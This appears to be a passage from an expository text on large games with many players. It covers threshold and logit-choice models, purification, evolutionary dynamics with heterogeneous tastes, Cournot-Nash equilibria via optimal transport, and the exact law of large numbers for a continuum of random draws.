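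In an example from Granovetter, 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2, …, 99. The person with threshold 0 acts first, which leads the person with threshold 1 to act, and so on until everyone has acted. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, only one person would act, although the two groups are almost identical.

Such an example is impossible in a continuum because one person's threshold has no effect on G. But the continuum shows why this group is so sensitive. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then G(x) = x and every share is an equilibrium, so a slight change in the distribution can move the outcome a long way. The logistic distribution with J = 3 has three separate equilibria, and a slight change in thresholds moves each only slightly.

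Macy and Evtushenko (2020) find that in threshold models, a little randomness in what individuals do can make the outcome less sensitive to such changes, and so more predictable. In Granovetter's second group, for instance, if one of the two people with threshold 2 acts by chance, the other follows, and then so does everyone else.

### More than two options

With many actions, the most common assumption is that the tastes θ_a are independent of each other and have a double exponential distribution (also called a Gumbel distribution) with scale s. The difference between two such tastes has the logistic distribution, and the share of people who prefer action a at state x is

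exp(F⁰_a(x)/s) / Σ_b exp(F⁰_b(x)/s).

Economists call this formula logit choice. A state in which every action's share equals the value of the formula is a logit equilibrium.

*Multinomial Choice with Social Interactions* applies logit choice to people who influence one another and gives conditions for several equilibria. If the app game has three apps, and each gives a user J times its share plus a personal taste, an even three-way split is always an equilibrium. With s = 1 and J = 2.9, there is also an equilibrium in which one app has 77 percent of the users and the other two have under 12 percent each. The even split is still stable at this value of J, meaning that small departures from it shrink when people respond to them. It becomes unstable only when J exceeds 3. With two apps, the other equilibria appear at exactly the value of J at which the even split stops being stable.

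### Tastes as a penalty on uneven shares

Logit choice also has a description without any differences between people. Hadikhanloo and colleagues define a regularised best response to x as the list of shares y that maximises

⟨F⁰(x), y⟩ − s·h(y),

where h is a strictly convex function that acts as a penalty. If h(y) = Σ y_a ln y_a, which is the negative of entropy, the penalty is lowest when all actions have equal shares, and the maximum is exactly the logit formula. For two apps, setting the derivative to zero gives J(2x − 1) = s·ln(y/(1 − y)), and solving for y gives the right-hand side of the equilibrium equation.

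To see how entropy relates to tastes, suppose that the common payoffs are fixed at π. When everyone takes their own best action, the population's total payoff is as large as possible. This total is ⟨π, y⟩ plus the sum of people's tastes for the actions they take. Let W(y) be the largest value this sum can reach over all ways of assigning people to actions with shares y. The population's choices then maximise ⟨π, y⟩ + W(y), so the penalty is −W.

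In the app game, W is the total attachment of the people who use the old app, provided they are the ones most attached to it. For logistic attachments with scale s, this total is

W = −s·(x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)),

or s times the entropy of the split. With s = 1, it is 0.69 at an even split, 0.26 if 93 percent use the new app and zero if everyone does. The penalty for an uneven split is thus the satisfaction that people lose by not using the app they like.

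Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove that such a representation exists for any model that adds random tastes to payoffs, not just for logit choice. They use it to study a version of fictitious play in which random shocks change players' payoffs before each choice. This process converges in several classes of games, including potential games and zero-sum games.

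The penalty gives the correct shares, but it doesn't determine who chooses each app. It is also consistent with identical people who all randomise, whereas people with fixed tastes each choose a particular app.

Differences in taste affect the equilibrium state in the same way as crowding. Hadikhanloo and colleagues show that, when the penalty has suitable derivatives, we can subtract them from the common payoffs and look for the ordinary equilibria of the resulting population game. With logit choice, this means replacing F⁰_a(x) by F⁰_a(x) − s·ln x_a. An action becomes less attractive as its share grows, because each additional user likes it less than the previous ones. In the app game, this effect outweighs the wish to conform if J is less than 2s. The adjusted game is then strictly monotone, which also shows that it has only one equilibrium.

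### Harsanyi's purification

As tastes weaken, the game approaches one in which everyone has the same payoff function. Hadikhanloo and colleagues show that any limit of regularised equilibria, as the weight on the penalty goes to zero, is an equilibrium of the game without the penalty. So any limit of logit equilibria as s goes to zero is an equilibrium of the population game with payoffs F⁰.

Suppose J is 3 and the new app has extra features worth 1 to everyone. Its common advantage is then 3(2x − 1) + 1 = 6x − 2. Without tastes, there are equilibria in which everyone uses the same app, and another in which one third use the new app and everyone is indifferent. With weak tastes, an equilibrium close to one third remains:

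| Scale of tastes s | Share using the new app | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.321 | people who prefer it by more than 0.075 |
| 0.01 | 0.332 | people who prefer it by more than 0.007 |
| 0 | 1/3 | any third of the population |

For any positive s, however small, almost everybody strictly prefers the option they choose. John Harsanyi discovered this in 1973 for games with finitely many players, each of whom has small private variations in payoff. To an opponent who cannot observe these variations, a player who always chooses a definite action appears to randomise. Harsanyi showed that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is a limit of pure equilibria of the games with these variations, as the variations shrink to zero.

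In the earlier sections, purification kept the game the same and divided the indifferent players into groups, although they had no reason to follow the division. Harsanyi's version changes the game slightly so that they have one.

Some games are exceptions, such as the one in which both apps always give the same common payoff, so that J is zero. Every split is then an equilibrium without tastes. With logistic tastes, half the people prefer each app for every positive s, so only the even split is a limit as s goes to zero.

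### How adoption changes over time

Suppose that people reconsider their choice at random times, on average once a month, and then take the app that is currently best for them. Ely and Sandholm show that the state then follows an equation of its own. In the app game, with t now measuring time in months, it is

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−J(2x − 1)/s)) − x.

The people who reconsider at any moment are a representative sample of the population, whichever app they have been using. The share of them who choose the new app therefore depends only on x and the distribution of tastes. With J = 3 and s = 1, an even split is an equilibrium but an unstable one, because x rises towards 0.93 if it starts above one half and falls towards 0.07 if it starts below.

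The state can stay constant while individuals are still switching. Suppose 93 percent of people use the new app, but the 7 percent on the old one are those who like the new one most. They switch to the new app as they reconsider, while people strongly attached to the old one switch back to it. Because everyone reconsiders at the same rate, these two flows are equal and the share stays at 93 percent. After t months, a fraction e⁻ᵗ of the misplaced people have yet to reconsider, or about 5 percent after three months.

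It often matters which people take which actions. In an auction, for example, Ely and Sandholm note that judging efficiency requires knowing who made which bids, not only the distribution of bids. They prove that an equilibrium assignment of people to actions is stable exactly when its state is stable under the equation for x. The proof has to account for the many different assignments that have the same state. Sandholm's companion paper, *Evolution in Bayesian games II*, applies the method to equilibria purified in Harsanyi's way. The equilibrium near one third in the last example is unstable, since a slightly larger share makes the new app better for many more people.

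Differences in taste also make the path predictable. If everyone is identical and the apps are tied, those who reconsider may choose either one. They might divide evenly, which changes nothing, or all choose the new app, which moves the population away from the tie. In a game that Josef Hofbauer described in 1995, a population of identical players can keep leaving a Nash equilibrium and returning to it forever. Ely and Sandholm show that if tastes differ even slightly, there is only one path from each starting point. Their result requires tastes to vary smoothly enough that a small change in the state changes the best action of only a small share of people.

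### When people with more to gain switch sooner

Someone who is very unhappy with an app may reconsider sooner than someone who barely prefers the alternative. *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics* (Zusai, 2018) shows that this difference in timing can change which equilibrium a population reaches.

In Zusai's example, the payoff from adopting is (49x − 1)/20 for everyone, where x is the share of people who adopt. We can think of the alternative as keeping one's present equipment, which is worth between 0 and 3 depending on the person. The share of people for whom it is worth less than θ is √(θ + 1) − 1. The equilibrium shares of adopters are 0, 0.20 and 0.25. If everyone reconsiders at the same rate, 0 and 0.25 are stable and 0.20 is the boundary between them.

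At a share of 0.25, adopting gives 0.5625, so in equilibrium the adopters are the quarter of the population whose equipment is worth less than that. Suppose instead that the adopters are the quarter whose equipment is worth the most, at least 2.06. Each of them could gain at least 1.5 by switching back, while the people who would adopt in equilibrium could gain at most 0.5625 by adopting. If everyone reconsiders at the same rate, equal numbers switch each way and the share stays at 0.25.

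Now suppose people switch at a rate proportional to the cube of their gain. The misplaced adopters then leave at least 19 times as fast as anyone joins. As they leave, adopting becomes less valuable, so the others lose their reason to join. The share of adopters falls to zero and never returns to 0.25.

So under this rule, we need the joint distribution of tastes and actions, not just the share of adopters, to predict what happens next. Zusai shows that this is generally true of rules under which people with different tastes switch at different rates. Even very close to an equilibrium, the share of adopters can temporarily move away from its equilibrium value while people switch to the actions that suit their tastes.

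Zusai calls an equilibrium share distributionally stable if the population returns to it from every nearby share, regardless of who the adopters are. In the example, a share of zero is distributionally stable because adopting gives everyone a negative payoff when fewer than 1 in 49 people have adopted, so everyone is better off keeping their present equipment. The share of 0.25 is not distributionally stable, although it is still stable if nearly all the adopters are people who prefer to adopt at that share.

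### What holds for many switching rules

Zusai's 2019 paper develops a general theory of how the joint distribution τ of tastes and actions changes over time. Each taste group has its own equation for how its members switch between actions. If people's switching rates change smoothly with payoffs, the path of τ is unique even if the distribution of tastes has no density. If people switch only to their best action, uniqueness requires that a small change in τ not change the best action of many people at once. If nobody leaves a best action, and members keep switching in any group where some are not playing a best action, then τ is constant exactly when it is an equilibrium distribution. In the population with misplaced app users, τ therefore keeps changing even though the share of app users stays at 93 percent.

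Stability is easier to establish in potential games. If the game without tastes has a potential f⁰(x), the game with tastes has one too:

f(τ) = f⁰(x) + the average of people's tastes for the actions they take.

When a small group switches to an action that is better for its members, f rises by approximately the payoff they gain. So as long as anyone is still moving, f keeps rising under any rule that on average moves the members of each taste group to better actions. Zusai proves that the population approaches the set of equilibria under every such rule that also meets the conditions for a unique path. An isolated equilibrium is stable if and only if it is a strict local maximum of f, so the same isolated equilibria are stable under all these rules. But which of them the population reaches from a given start can depend on the rule, as in the example with misplaced adopters.

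For the two apps, the highest value of f at a given share x is

J(x² + (1 − x)²)/2 + W,

with W as above. If s is 1 and J is 3, this is 1.44 at an even split and 1.56 at shares of 0.07 and 0.93, which are its two peaks. If J is 1, the even split is the only peak.

The average payoff includes the full J(x² + (1 − x)²), while this potential includes half of it. People who join an app make it more useful to its other users but ignore this benefit when they choose. If J is 1.5 and s is 1, the even split is the only equilibrium and gives an average payoff of 1.44. If 93 percent of people used the same app, the average would be 1.56.

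A subsidy can correct this. Sandholm proposed paying people at each moment for the benefit that their action currently brings to others, which here is J times the share of the app they use. This raises the effective strength of conformity from 1.5 to 3 and makes the average payoff (before subsidies) the potential of the new game. The even split then becomes unstable. The payer needs to observe only the current shares, not anyone's tastes. Sandholm proved the result for finitely many types of people, and Zusai extended it to a continuum of tastes. When an action becomes less attractive as more people take it, as with traffic, the same scheme leads to the best outcome from any starting point. With the apps, the population may settle on either one, even if the other is better.

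Many games have no potential, so Zusai (2020), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, tracks how much people could still gain by switching, net of any switching cost. Many rules that look irrational are optimal for people who face a random switching cost or who can choose from only some of the actions at any moment. In monotone games, the expected net gain under such rules falls until the population reaches equilibrium. This approach also works when people have different payoff functions, because we can still add up their gains.

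The argument doesn't work if people imitate others. In a monotone game, an action's payoff falls when too many people take it, but a person looking for someone to copy is also more likely to meet someone taking it. This can offset the lower payoff, so the population may not return to equilibrium.

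## Choosing a location: personal costs and optimal transport

The app users had a personal taste for each of a few options, whereas people choosing where to live or go on holiday have a personal cost for each of a continuum of options. Games with so many actions can lack a pure equilibrium, but *Optimal Transport and Cournot-Nash Equilibria* (Blanchet and Carlier, 2016) describes a large class of them in which the personal costs give almost every player a single best action.

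In their model, each player has a type t, such as a home address, and μ is the distribution of types. A player of type t who chooses location y pays

c(t, y) + V[ν](y),

where ν is the population state, here the distribution of chosen locations. The idiosyncratic part c doesn't depend on other people. The anonymous part V depends on the state and is the same for everyone who chooses y. If people are choosing a holiday resort, c is the cost of travelling from home. V can include crowding at the resort, its distance from where other people are staying, and fixed features such as how far it is from the sea.

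Each type has its own cost function, so this is a Mas-Colell game. An equilibrium is a joint distribution τ of types and locations, with marginal μ, under which almost everyone has the lowest cost available to them. Mas-Colell's existence theorem applies if V is continuous, but crowding usually makes it discontinuous. If people spread evenly along a beach gather in a thousand small groups, nobody moves far, but the density of people where they stand becomes much higher.

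Adding the two parts also excludes people who react differently to the same crowd, like the drivers who valued time differently. Su and colleagues allow such differences, but only with finitely many options.

### Transport plans

Suppose we know how many people live at each address and how many stay at each resort. A transport plan, or coupling, is a joint distribution with marginals μ and ν that gives the share of the population going from each address to each resort. The plan's transport cost is the average of c under it, and a plan is optimal if no other plan with the same marginals has a lower cost. Since μ is fixed, we write T(ν) for this lowest cost.

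For example, let c(t, y) = (t − y)²/2, and suppose that two people live at 0.2 and 0.6 and the available places are at 0.3 and 0.5. If the person at 0.2 goes to 0.3 and the other to 0.5, the total cost is 0.01. If they exchange places, it is 0.09. In general, the exchange raises the total cost by the distance between the homes multiplied by the distance between the places, here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With this cost, an optimal plan on a line therefore keeps people in the same order.

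The app game already contained a transport problem. W was the largest total satisfaction that any assignment of people to apps could achieve with given shares, which is minus the lowest transport cost.

### Every equilibrium is an optimal plan

Let τ be an equilibrium with state ν, and let φ(t) be the lowest total cost available to type t. Then

c(t, y) ≥ φ(t) − V[ν](y)

for all t and y, with equality for almost every pair under τ. If σ is any other plan with the same marginals, averaging both sides over σ gives

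∫ c dσ ≥ ∫ φ dμ − ∫ V[ν] dν = ∫ c dτ.

The middle expression depends only on the marginals, so it has the same value for both plans. Therefore no plan with these marginals has a lower cost than τ.

The proof works because exchanging places doesn't change the total of V across people. If an exchange could reduce the total travel cost, at least one person would be better off in another place and would already have moved there.

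The converse is false. Sending everyone to the same resort is an optimal plan for the state in which everyone is there, because it is the only plan that produces that state, but many people may prefer a less crowded resort. To find an equilibrium, we therefore also have to find the right state.

### People who like to live near others

Suppose that types are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and type t has a personal cost of (t − y)²/2 for living at y instead of t. Each person also has a cost of κ/2 times the mean squared distance to everyone else, so a larger κ means a stronger preference for living near others.

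If m is the mean location, the mean squared distance from y to the others is (y − m)² plus the variance of ν. One person's choice doesn't affect the variance, so type t only has to balance the distance from t against the distance from m. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives

(y − t) + κ(y − m) = 0, so y = (t + κm)/(1 + κ).

Averaging over all types gives m = (1/2 + κm)/(1 + κ), whose only solution is m = 1/2. The game therefore has one equilibrium, in which type t lives at (t + κ/2)/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, everyone moves halfway towards the centre, and the state is the uniform distribution on [0.25, 0.75]. With κ = 3, it is the uniform distribution on [0.375, 0.625].

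People can also approach this equilibrium by repeatedly responding to the last state. If κ is 1 and they start by expecting a mean of 0.9, their choices have a mean of 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. For any κ, each round multiplies the mean's distance from 1/2 by κ/(1 + κ). Blanchet and Carlier (2014) prove in *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case* that such a process converges for quadratic c if V is sufficiently convex in the location and responds weakly enough to the state.

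### The energy principle

In many of these games, V is the derivative of an energy E, which plays the role that a potential played with finitely many actions. This means that if we replace a small share ε of the distribution ν by the same share of another distribution ρ, E changes by approximately

ε ∫ V[ν] d(ρ − ν).

If V is a crowding cost f(ν(y)), where ν(y) is the density at y, the energy is ∫ F(ν(y)) dy with F′ = f. If V is an interaction cost ∫ φ(y, z) dν(z) with φ(y, z) = φ(z, y), the energy is one half of the average interaction cost across the population. The half is needed because a person who moves changes the total interaction cost of others by the same amount as their own.

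Blanchet and Carlier prove that if ν minimises T(ν) + E(ν), every optimal plan for ν is an equilibrium. To see why, let

J(τ) = ∫ c dτ + E(ν),

where ν is the state of τ. If ν minimises T + E and τ is an optimal plan for ν, then τ minimises J among all joint distributions with marginal μ. Suppose that a group of positive size could save money by moving. If a small fraction of the group moved, J would fall by approximately the amount they saved, which is impossible at a minimum.

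The proof doesn't need V to be continuous in the state, so it gives equilibria in games with crowding that Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't cover. We still have to show that a minimum exists, and Blanchet and Carlier do this for crowding costs that grow like a power or the logarithm of the density.

An equilibrium need not minimise J, but Machado, Mazanti and Pfeiffer (2025), in *From Nash to Cournot–Nash equilibria via Γ-convergence*, prove under weak assumptions that the equilibria with finite average cost are the critical points of J. At such a point, no small step towards another joint distribution lowers J to first order, although a larger step might.

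In the example with κ, suppose everyone moves towards the centre in proportion to their distance from it, so that they fill an interval of width w. The transport cost is then (1 − w)²/24 and the energy is κw²/24. Their sum is smallest at w = 1/(1 + κ), the width we found above.

The energy contains only half the interaction cost, so the average cost per person is (1 − w)²/24 + 2κw²/24. With κ = 1, this is lowest when people live between 1/3 and 2/3, where it is 1/36. In equilibrium it is 1/32, or 12.5 percent higher, because people consider their own cost of being far from others but ignore the equal cost they impose on them. A tax equal to each person's own interaction cost would correct this, since it has the same effect on choices as doubling κ. In a numerical example that also includes crowding, Blanchet and Carlier find that the equilibrium cost is about 1.8 times the optimal cost.

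### Congestion, attraction and uniqueness

If E is convex, every equilibrium minimises T + E, and if E is strictly convex, all equilibria have the same state. Congestion gives a strictly convex energy whenever the cost rises with density, but attraction usually doesn't give a convex one. In the example, E is κ/2 times the variance of ν, so it is zero if everyone lives at 0.25 or everyone lives at 0.75, but κ/32 if half the people live at each point.

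Strong congestion can make the total energy convex even when there is attraction. For instance, when V is the density plus ∫ φ(y, z) dν(z), the energy is convex if the integral of φ² over all pairs of locations is less than 1.

The equilibrium can also be unique when E is not convex. Instead of mixing the two states, we can place each person midway between the locations they have in each. Everyone then lives at 0.5 and the energy is zero. Robert McCann introduced this kind of averaging in 1997, and a function that is convex along such paths is called displacement convex. Blanchet and Carlier show that, on a line, T + E is strictly displacement convex if

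- c is a strictly convex function of t − y,
- the crowding cost rises with density,
- φ is symmetric and convex.

The game then has exactly one equilibrium. They prove a similar result in higher dimensions for quadratic c, with an extra condition on the crowding cost.

We can see how the two forces combine by adding a crowding cost of 0.01 times the density to the example with κ = 1. Let F(y) be the share of people living below y. An equilibrium keeps people in order, so the person at y has type F(y), and the condition for a best location becomes

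(y − F(y)) + 0.01F″(y) + (y − 1/2) = 0.

With s = y − 1/2, the solution is F(y) = 1/2 + 2s − 0.0121 sinh(10s), where the coefficient 0.0121 makes the density fall to zero at the ends. People now live between about 0.15 and 0.85 instead of 0.25 and 0.75. The density at the centre falls only from 2 to 1.88, so crowding mainly replaces the sharp edges with thinly populated outskirts.

### Why almost everyone has one best location

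Suppose two locations are equally good for type t. If their costs change at different rates as t changes, slightly higher types prefer one location and slightly lower types prefer the other, so the lowest cost φ(t) has a kink at t. When c is smooth, φ can have kinks only on a set of length zero. So if the types have a density, almost everyone has a single best location, whatever the state.

The argument requires that, for each t, the derivative of c with respect to t takes a different value at each location. Mathematicians call this the twist condition, and economists call it a generalised Spence–Mirrlees condition. It holds for (t − y)²/2, whose derivative is t − y. It also extends to types with several dimensions, such as addresses on a map.

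Under the twist condition, almost every type t has only one location, h(t). Every equilibrium distribution is therefore symmetric, as with the tastes for apps, and named players can produce it in a pure equilibrium even when the space of players is the unit interval.

The games in the section on two best actions violate the condition. In the first game, every player i has the cost (a + i)²(a − i)², which is the same for a and −a. In the game with left and right, the payoff is the sum of a personal part, −|a − i|, and an anonymous part. But the side affects only the anonymous part, so no difference between players can break a tie between left and right. Separating the personal and anonymous parts is therefore not enough to guarantee a pure equilibrium.

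The condition on types also matters, because if everyone has the same home and dislikes crowding, people of the same type must choose different locations, as the identical commuters had to choose different roads.

### Computing equilibria with entropy

Transport costs are expensive to compute on a fine grid of types and locations. In *Computation of Cournot-Nash equilibria by entropic regularization*, Blanchet, Carlier and Nenna (2016) make the problem easier by adding an entropy term to J:

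ε Σ τ_ty (ln τ_ty − 1).

Here τ_ty is the share of the population with type t at location y. The term penalises concentrated plans, and any minimiser of the new problem satisfies

τ_ty = μ_t exp(−(c(t, y) + V[ν](y))/ε) / Σ_z exp(−(c(t, z) + V[ν](z))/ε).

This is logit choice within each type, so the result is also an equilibrium of a game in which people of the same type have additional random tastes of scale ε.

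In the example with company but no crowding, we can find the regularised equilibrium by hand if people may live anywhere on the line. The locations of type t are normally distributed around the exact best location, with variance ε/(1 + κ). With κ = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for ε = 0.01 and 0.007 for ε = 0.0001.

If the state is known, we can compute the regularised plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm. We start with a table containing exp(−c(t, y)/ε), multiply each row by a number that gives the correct share of each type, then do the same for the columns and locations, and repeat. To find an equilibrium, we also have to find the state. Blanchet and colleagues keep the row step but replace the column step with one that reduces the weight of costly locations. For crowding, the new share ν_y solves

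ν_y = (current total of column y) · exp(−f(ν_y)/ε).

The procedure, with corrections carried over from earlier rounds, converges if the energy is convex and a technical condition holds. If attraction makes the energy nonconvex, the paper uses a second procedure, which holds the interaction cost fixed at the last state, solves the resulting convex problem, updates the state and repeats. The paper gives no proof that this converges, but if it does, the limit is a regularised equilibrium. The second procedure was also faster in a test where the two could be compared.

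A smaller ε gives a sharper answer but makes the calculation numerically less stable. As *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains, no value suits every problem, because only the size of the costs relative to ε matters. Congestion adds another difficulty because it spreads people out, as entropy does. For this reason, *A note on Cournot-Nash equilibria and Optimal Transport between unequal dimensions* (2022) tests the entropic method against repeated best responses only in games without congestion.

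### Interactions that have no energy

The energy principle requires symmetric interactions. A nightclub may bother a nearby library much more than the library bothers the club, so that φ(y, z) differs from φ(z, y). Blanchet and Carlier (2014) show that an equilibrium still exists if there is a suitable crowding cost. They fix the interaction cost at some state ν, find the state that solves the remaining minimisation problem, and use a fixed-point theorem to show that the two states coincide for some ν. If V is strictly monotone, as in the road game, the equilibrium state is unique even without an energy.

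Players may also contribute unequally to congestion. Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, study electric-car drivers who choose between finitely many charging stations and need different amounts of energy. A driver who needs 50 kilowatt-hours delays a driver who needs 10 by more than the second delays the first, so the game generally has no potential. If congestion at a station depends only on the total energy demanded there, we can make these effects symmetric by multiplying each driver's costs by the energy they need, which doesn't change how they rank the stations. This generally fails if congestion also depends on something else, such as parking time.

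Dupont and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists by adding random tastes with a Gumbel distribution. A fixed-point theorem gives an equilibrium for every positive scale of these tastes, and as the scale goes to zero they obtain a pure equilibrium of the original game. They assume that the players whose personal costs at two stations differ by any given amount form a group of size zero, so almost no player is indifferent between two stations.

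The equilibrium is unique if the cost of each station depends on finitely many weighted totals of its own users and never falls when those totals rise. Suppose there are two equilibria, and take the station whose congestion cost falls the most from the first to the second. Everyone who uses it in the first also uses it in the second, because no other station's cost falls by more. Its totals are then at least as high in the second, so its cost cannot be lower there.

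With attraction, the equilibrium need not be unique. In an example from the same paper, players x between 0 and 1 choose between two options with personal costs x and 1 − x, and the cost of each option falls by the share of players who choose it. If players up to s choose the first option, it costs player x x − s, while the second costs s − x. Players below s then prefer the first option and players above s prefer the second, so every s between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium.

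### Types that change over time

In *Cournot-Nash equilibrium and optimal transport in a dynamic setting* (Acciaio, Backhoff-Veraguas and Jia, 2020), players learn their types gradually. For example, each delivery company visits a series of sites and chooses a quick or a slow road to each one. At every site it collects a parcel for the next, and it incurs a penalty if it delivers a parcel marked "express" slowly. A company's type is its whole sequence of parcels, but it must choose each road without knowing the later parcels.

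This restricts the transport plans to those in which the choice of road, given the parcels so far, is independent of future parcels. Acciaio and colleagues call such plans causal and show that a version of the energy principle holds if we minimise only over causal plans. They also give what they describe as the first numerical method for causal transport problems, which again uses entropy.

In *Dynamic Cournot-Nash Equilibrium*, Backhoff-Veraguas and Zhang (2022) drop the assumptions that an energy exists and that personal and anonymous costs are separate. They prove existence with Kakutani's theorem and uniqueness under a monotonicity condition. They also show that repeated best responses converge to the equilibrium for a class of games with quadratic costs. They apply this to a game without a potential, in which traders sell their holdings over several periods and everyone's sales affect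 the price.

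## Market entry with privately observed random costs

In the example of people choosing where to live, the distribution of types was part of the game's description. In many applications, the personal part of a payoff is instead a random draw that only the player sees. Suppose a continuum of firms can enter a new market. Each firm's entry cost c is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the firm learns its own cost before deciding whether to enter. If a share x of the firms enters, an entrant earns 1 − x − c, and a firm that stays out earns nothing.

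A firm enters if its cost is below 1 − x, which happens with probability 1 − x. If the share of firms with such a cost equals this probability, then x = 1 − x, so x = 1/2. In equilibrium, firms with a cost below 1/2 enter and the others stay out.

The tunnel game had the same kind of cutoff, but there we knew how many drivers had each degree of dislike. Here we know only the probabilities for each firm, and we still have to derive a share of the population from them.

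### Which risk washes out

Before learning its cost, a firm expects a profit of 1/8, because it earns 1/2 − c if its cost c is below 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Its actual profit can be anything from 0 to 1/2. But if the share of firms with costs in any range equals the probability of that range, then half the firms enter and the average profit is 1/8 with certainty. If the firms agreed in advance to pool their profits and still followed the same cutoff, each would receive 1/8 whatever its cost.

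Now suppose that a shock θ between 0 and 1, such as a licence fee, raises every firm's cost, and that all firms know θ before they decide. A firm enters if c is below 1 − x − θ, so x = 1 − x − θ and

x = (1 − θ)/2.

If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the share of entrants x is 0.5 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The average profit, x²/2, is then 0.125 or 0.045. Pooling cannot remove this risk, because the shock affects all firms.

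Economists call the risk in a firm's own cost draw individual or idiosyncratic, and the risk in θ aggregate. Even in a finite market, the effect of individual risk on the market as a whole shrinks as the number of firms grows. With 100 firms, the share with a cost below 1/2 has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 firms it is half a point. Adding firms does not reduce the effect of θ.

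### When a share need not equal a probability

Let f(i, ω) be firm i's cost in outcome ω, where an outcome specifies the result of every draw. Under the ordinary law of large numbers, the average of the first n draws in a sequence approaches the mean as n grows. In a continuum, the share of firms with a low cost is the length of a set of points, and the law doesn't apply to lengths. Hammond (2023), in *The Monte Carlo Integral of a Continuum of Independent Random Variables*, recounts how economists relied on it anyway. Robert Lucas, for example, wrote in 1980 that "with a continuum of agents, there is no aggregative uncertainty". Judd (1985), in *The law of large numbers with a continuum of IID random variables*, and Feldman and Gilles (1985), in *An expository note on individual risk without aggregate uncertainty*, then drew economists' attention to the problem.

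In the standard construction of independent draws, every event with a defined probability depends on the costs of at most countably many firms. Such a group has size zero, so these probabilities do not restrict the rest of the population. Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, describe an absurd consequence. For any function h on the interval, we can extend the probabilities to more events so that, in almost every outcome, almost all firms have the costs given by h. If h is 0.1 everywhere, almost every outcome gives almost every firm a cost of 0.1, even though each firm's cost is still uniform and independent of the others. The share of firms with a cost below 1/2 is then 1, although each firm has a probability of 1/2 of such a cost.

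Other extensions give the expected share of one half. Hammond states that independent, identically distributed draws on the unit interval almost surely form a non-measurable function, which would leave the share undefined. That claim cannot hold for every assignment of probabilities, since the function h in the absurd example can be measurable. But independence alone doesn't determine the share.

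Feldman and Gilles pointed out that even if half of all firms have a low cost, low-cost firms can't make up half of every subinterval of the unit interval, because no measurable set does.

### The exact law of large numbers

In the absurd example, the order of averaging matters. Averaging over outcomes first gives each firm a low cost with probability 1/2, while averaging over firms first gives a low-cost share of 1. By Fubini's theorem, the order doesn't matter if f is jointly measurable, meaning measurable as a function of the pair (i, ω).

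Joint measurability usually refers to the product space, whose measurable sets are generated by combinations of a group of firms with an event. This space has too few measurable sets. If independent draws are jointly measurable in it, almost all of them must be constants. Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, therefore enlarges the collection of measurable sets of pairs but requires that Fubini's theorem remain true. In the resulting Fubini extension, every integrable function g satisfies

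∫ (∫ g dP) dλ = ∫ (∫ g dλ) dP,

where P is the probability of outcomes and λ the size of groups.

To derive the exact law for the entry game, let g(i, ω) be 1/2 if firm i has a cost below 1/2 and −1/2 otherwise. For any group S of positive size, let

G(ω) = ∫_S g(i, ω) dλ(i).

This is the size of the low-cost part of S minus half the size of S, so we want to show that it is zero.

1. For two independent firms i and j, the expected value of g(i, ω)g(j, ω) is the product of the two expected values, which is zero.
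2. The square of G is a double integral of these products over pairs of firms in S. In a Fubini extension we can take expectations inside both integrals, so the expected value of G² is zero.
3. Since G² is never negative, G is zero in almost every outcome. Exactly half of S therefore has a low cost.

With finitely many firms, the double sum also pairs each firm with itself, and these terms produce the random variation in the share. In a continuum, such pairs have measure zero. The proof still works if a firm's cost is related to those of a negligible group of others, so Sun requires only essential pairwise independence, meaning that almost every firm's draw is independent of almost every other firm's.

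The same argument works for any other cost level, and so for the whole distribution of costs. If firms have different probabilities, the share in each group is the average of its members' probabilities.

Sun also proved a converse. If chance has no effect on the distribution of draws in any group, the draws must be essentially pairwise independent. The condition has to hold for every group, not only for the population as a whole. If one coin toss decides whether the lower or the upper half of the firms has low costs, the share of low-cost firms in the population is always one half, but the share within each half is either zero or one, depending on the toss.

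The exact law applies to every group, so it requires a richer player space than the unit interval. Sun and Zhang construct one by extending length to more subsets of the interval. They divide the interval into as many disjoint sets as it has points, each so scattered that every Lebesgue measurable set containing it has length 1. Firms in the same set share a draw, and draws are independent across sets. Each of these sets has size zero in the extended measure, so the draws are essentially pairwise independent.

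An extension is called rich if it carries independent uniform draws for the whole population. *Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* (2019) explains that we can then also construct independent draws with any other distributions.

### Idiosyncratic payoffs after the draws

Khan and Sun's (2002) survey of pure equilibria in large games, *Non-cooperative games with many players*, gives a prominent place to idiosyncratic shocks, private information and anonymity. The exact law connects such shocks with the earlier models. Once the costs are realized, each firm has a definite payoff function, and the game is an ordinary one. Which firm has which payoff function depends on the outcome, but the distribution μ of payoff functions is the same in almost every outcome. A single equilibrium distribution of Mas-Colell's game therefore describes almost every outcome.

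In the entry game, this distribution is symmetric, so a firm needs to know only its own cost to decide whether to enter. If θ is also random, μ depends on θ but not on the individual draws.

### Alternatives to a Fubini extension

We can also keep the unit interval and redefine the average. Hammond proposes drawing firms at random one after another and averaging their realised costs. By the ordinary law of large numbers, this average approaches 1/2 with probability one. He calls the limit a Monte Carlo integral and suggests interpreting the integrals in existing economic models this way. Truman Bewley had used a simpler definition in 1986, averaging each individual's expectation over the population. Neither definition gives the set of low-cost firms a length.

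Another option is to drop countable additivity. Feldman and Gilles noted that the law is compatible with independence if there are countably many players and their measure is only finitely additive. *An Abstract Law of Large Numbers* (Al-Najjar and Pomatto, 2019) proves a strong form of the law for any atomless finitely additive measure on players that makes the relevant averages measurable. *A note on the absurd law of large numbers in economics* applies finite additivity to the probabilities of outcomes instead of the measure on players. The law can then hold in every group of positive size, whatever the player space.

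The simplest solution is to define the game by distributions and assume that shares equal probabilities. This is enough for the entry game because profits depend only on x. We need a Fubini extension if we want to model individual firms with their own cost draws, or to derive the law of large numbers from independence.

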